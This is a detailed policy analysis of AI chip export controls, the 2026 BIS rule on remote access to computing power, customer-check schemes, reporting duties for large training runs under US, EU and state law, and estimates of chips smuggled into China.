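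Nvidia's main objection is that the controls strengthen its Chinese competitors. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that America is best served when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He accepts that American customers should get the most advanced chips first and in larger numbers. The Business Times opinion article *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls his warning about Huawei the strongest argument against the controls. With Nvidia shut out, Huawei gets a protected home market in which to increase production and improve its chips. Revenue from legal sales would also help pay for American research.

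Nvidia has a commercial interest in arguing that the controls could push Chinese developers to Huawei for good, but the argument may still be right. Those developers prefer Nvidia's chips partly because of CUDA, the software used to program them, and withholding the chips gives the United States leverage only while developers want them. If they switch permanently, Washington loses its influence over what they train. However, Beijing was already pursuing self-reliance before the controls, and Nvidia's near-zero revenue in China suggests that looser rules may not win the market back. Supporters also cite testimony that the controls have slowed China's progress in making AI chips.

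Opponents of tighter controls take smuggling cases as proof that chips get past the restrictions, and see no reason to expect stricter ones to work. Supporters think a lead is worth protecting even with imperfect enforcement, and blame the smuggling partly on a shortage of inspectors. Kessler asked Congress in July for an extra $215 million, which would bring the BIS budget to $450 million and pay for more than 300 new enforcement officers.

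### The AI Overwatch Act

The Commerce Department can currently loosen the chip controls without asking Congress. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review and block licences for advanced chips going to China and other rivals. Its sponsor, Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, modelled it on the review of foreign arms sales that Congress has carried out since 1976. His committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, as Roll Call (2026) reports. That version would also have banned sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026).

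The AI Overwatch Act's best chance of becoming law is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Trump would find hard to veto. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that lawmakers added the act to the 2027 defence bill in July and that Nvidia and AMD lobbied the White House to remove or soften it. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

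Support grew in November, after Huang acknowledged an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer suspected of passing restricted chips to China. Lawmakers then circulated a stricter text that would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. Lau and colleagues report that Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson and House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries both favour adding chip restrictions to the final bill. Nvidia has also softened its opposition and signalled that it could support some government limits.

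As of 3 December 2026, Congress had not settled the final text and the AI Overwatch Act was not law. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, gives at least a couple of the pending chip measures up to a 65 per cent chance of passing. His estimate is not specific to the AI Overwatch Act. A year earlier, a measure that would have given American buyers priority for chips was dropped from the final defence bill after Huang met Trump.

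### Buyers' nationality and published weights

US law can restrict who gets AI chips. Nvidia redesigned its products for China twice to stay within the limits, and it can't openly sell Blackwell chips there. Whether the government uses this power depends heavily on the president, who blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China and allowed them again within about three months. The AI Overwatch Act would make such reversals harder.

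The larger weakness is that the rules choose between buyers without considering whether they publish their models. Exporters have to tell BIS about a buyer's security measures, military connections and remote customers, but not about whether it releases model weights. Meta needed no export licence for the American clusters on which it trained Llama, whose weights it then gave away. A Chinese developer would face the same presumption of denial for Blackwell chips whether it published all its models or kept them private.

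Export controls on AI chips depend on a developer's country, which only roughly indicates whether it publishes its model weights. Several leading open-weight developers are Chinese, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, so the controls restrict some companies that publish weights. Other developers that publish weights are in countries that can still receive advanced chips. In late 2025, the Commerce Department approved exports of tens of thousands of them to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. A state-funded institute in the UAE had already published Falcon 180B.

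Some American politicians worry about Chinese open weights. Moolenaar warned in 2025 that with enough H20s, China could build powerful models and distribute them worldwide, possibly for free. He was concerned about losing market share to China, and that loss would be just as great if the models were safe. Huang has defended open models as useful to American innovation and safety research. They disagree about which country benefits from open weights, and a rule based on either view would not single out dangerous models.

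One condition in the January 2026 rule covers model weights. A buyer that rents out computing power must promise not to transfer weights trained on the licensed chips to any user not listed in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu all run cloud services, so the condition could apply to them. Read literally, it might prevent Alibaba from publishing the weights of a model trained on its H200s, since anyone could then download them. But the condition appears among measures to keep military users away from the chips, and US export rules generally exempt published information. The rule does not specify whether publication counts as a transfer, and so few H200s have been delivered that developers have had little opportunity to find out.

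## Customer checks and licences for rented computing power

Until November 2026, a Chinese developer that could not legally buy an H100 could usually rent one in another country. It signed a contract with a compute provider, a company that rents out computing power in its data centres. The developer's engineers then sent their training jobs over the internet to a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and brought back only the model weights.

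### Why renting was not an export

US export law applies to goods, software and technology that someone ships or transmits. In January 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that supplying computing power through the cloud fell outside its rules, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS likewise did not treat software as exported when foreigners ran it on an American server, as long as they could not download the code.

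The October 2023 rule on Chinese-owned buyers did not clearly restrict renting chips to Chinese companies. It covered exports "for an entity" based in China, but did not specify whether a data centre that rents chips to a Chinese company holds them "for" that company. As demand for chips fell in China, it rose in Southeast Asia. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly appeared among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips. Smugglers probably took some of these chips to China, but renting them out appeared to be legal.

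### A know-your-customer scheme

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require compute providers to establish who their customers are, as banks must before providing certain services. At the time, American cloud companies could rent out advanced chips without verifying who was using them.

A bill introduced in July 2023 would have banned cloud access to controlled chips for users in China and Macau. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban. They expected American companies to lose customers while China built its own chips or rented computing power elsewhere. They also thought that rented compute was easier to control than sold chips. Once a chip has left the country, the exporter can't take it back, and many small shipments can add up to a large cluster. A compute provider already knows how many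 chip-hours each customer uses, because it bills for them, and it can cut the customer off at any time.

The proposed scheme would apply only above a threshold, set as a total number of operations high enough to exempt ordinary customers. The government would revise the threshold regularly as training became more efficient. Above it, providers would have to collect information about their customers, look for fraud, keep records and report anyone who matched the government's "high-risk" profile. The Commerce Department would need enough expert staff to design the scheme with industry and enforce it. The US government would also have to persuade other countries to adopt similar checks, since otherwise customers could rent abroad.

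A developer could get around the scheme by splitting a training run between several providers, so that each sees too little to report. Egan and Heim wanted providers to work together to catch this, and asked the government to explain how providers could share information without breaking competition law. The scheme also leaves out training that developers do on their own chips, which many large developers have. They suggested that it might later cover companies' internal computing, but left the details for further research. Without that extension, customer checks would have missed Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on its own clusters.

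### The 2024 proposal for American cloud providers

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and ensure that foreign resellers of their services did the same. Providers would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer's contract could allow it to train a large AI model capable of aiding cyberattacks.

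The reporting duty came from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which set an interim threshold of 10²⁶ operations for such models. Of the training runs described earlier, only those for Claude Opus 4, Grok 3 and Grok 4 exceed that figure. The government would have learned from a report that a foreign developer was about to produce a frontier model on American hardware, in time to ask questions, but the report would not have stopped the run.

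The department had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the proposal appears never to have taken effect. The identity checks rested on a separate order that Trump signed in January 2021, so the department could revive them. In June 2026, Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a weaker measure in Congress, the Cloud Security Act, which would let providers report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

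### The November 2026 rule

BIS published an interim final rule on remote access on 19 November 2026. Such a rule has legal force immediately, and the agency can revise it after public comment. Comments are open until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In its announcement, BIS (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

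The stated reasons for the rule concern security. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and the military balance. Like the earlier chip controls, the rule does not consider whether a customer plans to publish its model weights.

BIS made the supply of chips to a data centre depend on who will use them, rather than banning rentals to Chinese companies. Under section 744.24 of the export regulations, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country such as China. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the processing scores of all the chips involved.

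| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to cross the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The threshold is low compared with the Biden administration's abandoned rule of January 2025, which would have let each customer import more than twice as much computing power a year without a licence. Renting 750 H100s for 90 days provides about a sixteenth of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. But total processing performance (TPP) measures speed, so a customer that keeps those 750 chips for a year stays under the threshold while doing four times as much computation. Egan and Heim's threshold would have distinguished between the two rentals because it counts total operations.

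### How the rule works in practice

If a Taiwanese manufacturer wants to sell servers containing 1,000 H100s to a data centre in Norway, BIS expects it to first obtain the results of the data centre's checks on who its customers are, including whether anyone in a D:5 country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. BIS also expects the manufacturer to be able to show it these results.

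In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the manufacturer knows of a prohibited use unless the manufacturer resolves the doubt before shipping. Without this presumption, a seller would minimise its legal risk by not asking.

The manufacturer then has to add up the computing power. If a Chinese games company will rent 800 of the H100s, its share is about 12.7 million TPP and the sale needs a licence. The operator could not avoid this by putting 400 chips in each of two buildings and running them as one system, because BIS adds together "linked data centers". These are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole, even if their only connection is digital.

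It is less clear how to count several small Chinese customers. WilmerHale describes the total as the access that covered companies receive, which suggests ten unrelated start-ups with 80 H100s each would cross the threshold together. By contrast, Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the threshold in terms of a single company.

BIS covers any customer that trains models for a D:5 company, takes part in training them or provides models to one, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A Singaporean contractor that trains a model for Alibaba would therefore be covered, even if it had no Chinese owner.

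Read literally, "providing" models could reach much further, and might include a European developer that rents a cluster and posts the resulting weights online, where Chinese companies can download them. BIS probably did not intend this, because the same rule abolishes the Biden administration's controls on model weights and because published information is generally exempt. But a cautious data centre operator might still question an open-weight developer closely.

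If the data centre starts with only Norwegian customers and signs up the Chinese games company a year later, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer of the chips. The operator then needs a licence, even if it had no part in importing them. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that when a sale needs no licence, the supplier must warn the buyer that a later change of use may require one.

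Data centres that were already renting more than the threshold to D:5 companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Under the rule, those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". BIS reviews licence applications under the new control case by case.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which shops and social media companies use to rank or suggest products and content. The system must do nothing else, and the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. A system that generates text, images or software does not qualify. The same chips can rank videos or train a language model, so the exemption relies heavily on the supplier's account of how the chips are used. Katten notes that the rule's introduction seems to contradict the exemption, because it lets operators serving recommender systems continue for 90 days and then requires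 a licence.

### New licences for five countries

BIS also now requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips are for. It judges the risk of diversion in these countries to be higher than normal, and will consider how well each one enforces its own controls and cooperates with American officials.

Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier reports each month on what it has sent. An American cloud company can keep expanding in Malaysia without these licences, while a Malaysian competitor must apply for them. But if the American company rents more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese customers, section 744.24 applies to it as well.

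### An older control, reinterpreted

In the introduction to the new rule, BIS also reinterpreted its October 2023 rule. According to BIS, exporting chips "for an entity" in China has always included sending them to a data centre where a Chinese company remotely uses more than half of the total computing power. BIS advises companies that broke the 2023 rule under this interpretation to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable, and they are hard to reconcile with the advice of 2009 and 2014.

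This test depends on a customer's share of the data centre, so it can catch arrangements that the new threshold misses. In the Norwegian example, a Chinese company renting 600 of the 1,000 H100s would use 9.5 million TPP, which is below the threshold. But it would have 60 per cent of the data centre, so the sale would need a licence under the older control. At 400 chips, neither test would apply.

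Nvidia began applying a similar test before BIS published the rule. Earlier in November, it told data centre operators that 51 per cent of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*.

### Whether BIS has the authority

Congress gave BIS power over the export and transfer of goods, software and technology. WilmerHale argues that the new rule appears to extend this power to a service that foreign companies provide from facilities outside the United States, and that it is unclear whether the law allows every part of the rule. BIS calls the new control a "logical extension" of existing ones.

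The doubt has some support from BIS itself, which had pressed Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026) explains that the act would let the Commerce Department require a licence before foreigners use controlled technology over a network. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee. It had not become law when WilmerHale wrote about it on 18 November. If the Senate does not pass the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

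BIS's legal case seems strongest for new shipments, since the licence applies to a physical chip crossing a border and export rules have long depended on what the buyer will do with the goods. Its case is weaker when an operator merely takes on a different customer for chips it already owns. Its case for the 90-day deadline looks weakest. WilmerHale points out that BIS does not identify which existing prohibition those licences would lift.

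The act would settle most of this for the future, but not whether renting to Chinese companies was already illegal in 2023. A court could also decide the question if someone sues, but many data centre operators may prefer not to sue because they will need BIS's goodwill when they next want chips.

### The objection that renters will turn to Huawei

Nvidia objects that chip controls drive Chinese developers to Huawei, and this objection also applies to controls on renting chips. When a developer switches from rented Nvidia chips to Huawei's, the US government also can no longer observe its training.

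In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman compares the chip measures proposed for the defence bill to Congress's 1998 decision to place commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded to that decision by designing satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of American controls. He sees the same thing happening with AI chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

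Supporters of restrictions on renting reply that banning a company from buying chips achieves little if it can still use them over the internet. Gottheimer complained that China could dodge the controls by "simply renting what they can't buy". The Huawei figures also support the objection less than they seem to. Huawei's shipments nearly doubled while Chinese companies could still rent Nvidia chips abroad, so renting was not holding Huawei back much, although its sales might have grown even faster if those companies had been unable to rent.

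The rule partly addresses the objection. Chinese companies can still rent several hundred H100s without a licence, and BIS can approve larger contracts. If it approves them often, many Chinese customers will keep using American technology, but some may also get enough compute for a serious training run. China's government still opposes the rule. In Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun calls it "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction".

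### Four hard cases

The rule would cover a Chinese developer that set up a shell company in Singapore, with a local director and local shareholders on paper, and rented 2,000 H100s in its name. Suppliers have to ask about indirect ownership and control, a requirement BIS added to stop companies escaping the rule through restructurings and spin-offs. The rule would also apply because the shell would be training models for a D:5 company.

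Evasion is hard to detect. The rule penalises a data centre that stays silent, but one that passes on convincing false documents gives the supplier no reason for suspicion. The supplier is also two steps away from the person who is lying. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Commerce has said it may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or by blacklisting companies. This gives foreign governments a reason to investigate shell companies themselves.

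A developer could instead use its own name and spread its work across unconnected data centres. Suppose it rents 700 H100s from each of five unrelated operators in Europe, and each site has at least 1,400. The developer's share of each site is below 12,000,000 TPP and never more than half of the site's chips. No operator seems to need a licence, yet the developer has 3,500 H100s. If it then connected the sites itself to train one model, BIS might argue that they had become linked, but the operators might not know. Egan and Heim wanted providers to address this weakness by sharing information, but BIS's rule does not appear to require that. The same plan would be harder in Malaysia or Singapore, where new chips for operators without an American parent need a licence anyway.

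Buying nothing from American companies does not automatically exempt a data centre. Under the foreign direct product rule, a European company's chips can need a licence if TSMC makes them. The controls are harder to enforce for Huawei's chips. BIS warned in May 2025 that Huawei had probably produced its Ascend chips in breach of US export rules, which would make it risky for others to use them. But the November rule relies on suppliers to question their customers, and Huawei has no reason to do that for the US government. A chip made in China without any American technology would be outside the rule.

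The last case is a data centre in the United States. Chips in Texas have not left the country, so National Law Review concludes that the rule's terms do not cover renting them out. A Chinese company could rent 5,000 H100s there without triggering section 744.24. American officials could investigate an American provider more easily than a foreign one, and the provider could end the contract at any time, but someone would first have to notice a problem. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have required the provider to verify the customer's identity and report the largest training runs.

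## Reporting large training runs to governments

A reporting duty requires a developer to tell a government about a training run, but not to wait for permission as a licence would. A developer that reports on time can still finish training and publish the weights. The report gives the government time to ask questions, test the model or use its other powers before anyone can download the weights.

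Some laws use training compute only to decide which developers must publish safety plans or report accidents. The European Union also requires developers to notify it when a model's training compute crosses a threshold. The US government briefly collected reports on training runs under a 2023 executive order that is no longer in force.

### The US order of 2023

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, powerful general-purpose models with potentially dangerous uses. Until the department set its own criteria, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, which was still too high to cover AlphaFold 2.

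Companies had to describe their current and planned training, their safety test results, who owned and possessed the weights, and how the weights were protected. The order did not specifically require companies to say whether they planned to publish the weights.

Anyone who acquired or owned a very large computing cluster also had to report it. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit speed. But 32,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, so a developer could cross the model threshold without owning a reportable cluster. A company with a reportable cluster would have come to the government's attention even if it claimed not to be doing any large training runs.

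The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September. The proposal (Federal Register, 2024) would have required companies to notify BIS each quarter of any training run above 10²⁶ operations planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent them questions to answer within 30 days. It expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies, which together would spend 5,000 hours a year complying.

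The proposal had at least two gaps. A developer that decided on 20 April to start a ten-week run could finish it in early July, before the report was due on 15 July. The proposal also applied the threshold to each run separately and defined fine-tuning as training in its own right. Read literally, it would have allowed a developer to use 8 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining and 4 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning without reporting either.

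BIS had not finalised the rule by November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws. President Trump rescinded Biden's order two months later. His own order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government access to some models for 30 days before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that this review is voluntary and that models qualify based on their cyber capabilities, not their training compute. The order also explicitly rules out licensing, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

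EY (2026) describes a bipartisan House discussion draft that would go further by requiring audits, transparency reports and incident reports from frontier developers, but the draft is several steps from becoming law.

### The thresholds compared

The table covers duties on developers and cluster owners. The Commerce Department's proposal for cloud providers to report foreign customers was separate.

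| Regime | Who reports | Compute threshold | What and when | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order, 2023 | Model developers and owners of large clusters | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for biological data; clusters of 10²⁰ per second | Current and planned activity, on an ongoing basis | None of its own | Rescinded January 2025 |
| BIS proposal, 2024 | US companies and anyone located in the US | 10²⁶ operations per run; clusters above 10²⁰ per second | Quarterly, looking six months ahead | None of its own | Not finalised |
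| EU AI Act | Companies placing models on the EU market | 10²⁵ FLOP in total | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold or knowing the model will reach it | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning | Transparency report by release; serious incidents within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only | In force |
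| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 10²⁶ operations | Safety incidents within 72 hours | Civil penalties | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

Illinois has its own measure, SB 315, but it would be unsafe to assume that it copies California's thresholds or duties.

The open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but below California's threshold of 10²⁶. A developer could publish the weights of a model trained with that much compute without becoming a frontier developer under California law.

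### What California requires

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), does not require developers to tell the state when they start a training run. A "large" frontier developer, one whose group had revenue above $500 million the previous year, must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Normally every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. These confidential summaries could alert officials to a dangerous model before its release.

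Publishing weights counts as deployment under the law, because it makes the model available for others to modify or copy. The developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases the weights, so officials might first learn of the model when it is already online.

Smaller frontier developers also have to publish a transparency report and report serious incidents, but SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A well-funded start-up with little revenue could train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, publish the weights without a transparency report and face no fine under the law.

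### Crossing the EU threshold with an open model

Under the current text of the European Commission's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and so counts as a model with systemic risk. All the compute used to train the model counts towards the total.

Suppose a German company with 4,000 H100s plans to train a model using 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and publish the weights under an open-source licence. At the per-chip speed Meta achieved with Llama 3.1, training would take about 145 days and cross the threshold around day 72. If the company waited until then to start counting the two weeks, its notice would be due around day 86.

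The notice is probably due much earlier, because under the European Commission's *Article 52* the two weeks can also start when it becomes known that the model will reach the threshold. The law's reason, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, is that developers plan training carefully and allocate compute in advance. The German company knows from its budget that it will cross the threshold, so it may have to notify the Commission before training begins. The notice must include the company's compute estimate and the method behind it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

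The company can argue in its notice that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the European Commission rejects the argument, the company loses the exemptions that open-source models usually receive, including the exemption from documentation duties in the Commission's *Article 53*.

| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
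| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Exempt | Required |
| Give documentation to companies building on the model | Exempt | Required |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Exempt | Required |
| Follow a copyright policy | Required | Required |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Required | Required |
| Test the model and reduce systemic risks | Not required | Required |
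| Report serious incidents | Not required | Required |
| Protect the model against cyberattack | Not required | Required |

The last three duties come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. Before releasing the model, the company has to test it against people trying to misuse it, document the results, and assess and reduce the risks of release. It also has to secure the weights and the hardware that stores them. It can show that it complies by following the EU's voluntary code of practice or by another means that satisfies the Commission. Meta declined to sign the code.

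The company does not need a licence or other approval from the Commission, and the law sets no waiting period between the notice and the release. But the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a provider that refuses. According to EUbusiness's *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models*, the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission could use them while the German company still held the only copy of the weights.

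These powers and duties achieve much less after a company releases a model's weights. The company must still report serious incidents, but it may never hear of them, and a recall would remove only the files on its own site. Securing the weights against theft also has little purpose once anyone can download them.

Someone who removes the model's safeguards will usually have no duties as a provider. BDO's *Navigating the AI Act* explains that a company that modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the German model, that threshold is about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, far more than fine-tuning usually takes.

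The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the 10²⁵ threshold as "currently under review". Raising it would keep attention on the largest developers but exempt models like Llama 3.1 405B from the extra duties. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that regulators adjust thresholds as developers need less compute to reach the same performance, which suggests lowering them. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk based on, for example, its test results or number of users. That could catch a dangerous model, but the Commission would have to find out about it first.

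### How a regulator could notice an unreported run

A developer that wants to avoid scrutiny can choose not to report a training run, but a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 3,200 H100s for 90 days, which leaves several traces.

Renting the chips would cost roughly $10 million to $20 million at the prices used earlier. A cloud provider would notice a bill that size, but a company serving a popular chatbot could run up the same bill. Training usually requires many chips to work in step, so the provider could look at how the chips communicate to help distinguish training from serving. A developer could still split its rentals between providers or use its own chips, which would generate no rental bill.

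Grid operators can see how much electricity a data centre uses. When Meta trained Llama 3.1, its data centre's power use swung by tens of megawatts as thousands of chips paused or restarted together. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs only about 4 megawatts before cooling, so its swings would be smaller and harder to detect in a large data centre. Batteries can also smooth them out. Even a clear signal shows only that a large job is running, not which model it is training or how close the model is to a threshold.

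Chip sales are a better guide to who could train a large model than to who is training one. A company with 75,000 H100s could complete the run with less than 5 per cent of them. Second-hand and smuggled chips may not appear in the manufacturer's records.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose combining a global chip registry with customer checks and audits of computing logs. They want to make it possible to halt large training runs worldwide, a much more ambitious aim than collecting reports. But the same records would help a regulator check a developer's report against evidence from someone else. Logs would be the most useful because they could show what the chips were doing, although an owner trying to hide a run might falsify them.

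Employees may be the most likely source of information about unreported training runs. SB 53 protects staff responsible for handling serious safety incidents if they disclose a violation of the law or a substantial danger to the public, but a developer's failure to report a training run would not in itself violate SB 53.

Open-weight models are unusually easy to check after release, because anyone can count the parameters. By the 6ND formula, a model with 405 billion parameters, all of them active, crosses 10²⁵ FLOP after training on about 4.1 trillion tokens. If the developer also discloses how much data it used, a regulator can calculate whether the developer should have reported the training run, though a fine at that point is too late to prevent the release.

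### What notice adds to a limit on chips

Chip controls give governments little information about what developers with legal access are training. A reporting duty can provide that information. The EU's rule could give officials several weeks or months before a model's release in which to test it or press the developer to withhold it.

The notice helps only if officials have the power and the will to act. The US government has shown some willingness to intervene without a general reporting law. According to the Congressional Research Service, the government required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. This was possible because Anthropic could switch off access. With an open-weight model, the government would have to intervene before release, when advance notice matters most.

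Reporting also depends on the developer being within the law's reach and, unlike a limit on chips, on the developer complying. The BIS proposal would not have covered a Chinese company training on chips in China. The EU's rules can apply to such a company if it offers its model in the EU, even for free as part of a business, and foreign companies with systemic-risk models must appoint a representative there. But a developer with no staff, assets or revenue in the EU has little to fear from a fine, and Europeans can still download weights that it posts elsewhere.

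## How many chips are smuggled or rented abroad

The case for controlling chips assumes that too few of them get past the law to train a frontier model. Chinese developers obtain advanced foreign chips through three channels:

- legal purchase of chips that US rules allow, such as the H20 before April 2025;
- diversion, the movement of legally exported chips to a user or country that no licence covers;
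- rental of chips in a third country, which was lawful in most cases before BIS restricted it in November 2026.

News reports often treat diversion and rental as one thing, although only rented chips remain under a compute provider's control.

Legal sales are the easiest to count because sellers record them. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between their launch in 2024 and the April 2025 restriction, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Those chips had about as much computing power as 220,000 H100s. Smugglers don't publish sales records, so every estimate of the total number of smuggled chips relies on modeling.

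### Estimates of the total

In October 2023, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2023) estimated that Chinese buyers could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year if they tried. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (CNAS 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips would have supplied about 10 per cent of the training compute China acquired that year, with a range of 1 to 40 per cent.

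The figure comes from a simulation that repeatedly draws plausible values for each unknown. Reselling controlled chips is legal inside China, so many sellers advertise openly. Reporters had found about 70 of them. CNAS assumed that between 38 and 150 sellers each sold between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. For example, 75 sellers each selling 130 chips a month would sell 117,000 a year in total. The model also includes a 20 per cent chance that cloud companies in Southeast Asia were diverting larger orders.

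Sales per seller are the weakest part of this calculation. News reports implied an average of about 200 chips a year, but they also described single orders of 2,000 or more. CNAS acknowledges that it focused on how smuggling could succeed and probably underestimated the difficulties, which would make its figure too high. As a rough check, it searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The listings implied a stock equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, although CNAS considers the data patchy and probably unreliable.

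Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling into China in two ways, one based on exports and the other on sales in China. The first listed public allegations of diverted or missing chips from 2024 and 2025, reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated claims, and then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. The second multiplied the number of sellers by their likely sales, as CNAS had done.

The two medians were about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a faster Blackwell chip counts as more than one. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 660,000 by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China.

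The table compares these results with CNAS's and with a 2025 estimate by Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk. The figures are medians, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets.

| Year | Model | Smuggled chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
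| 2025 | Zakaria | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

The three medians are fairly close, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because Zakaria started from CNAS's figure for 2024 and Epoch AI used CNAS's method for the Chinese side of its estimate. If CNAS misjudged how many chips a typical seller sells, all three estimates probably share the error.

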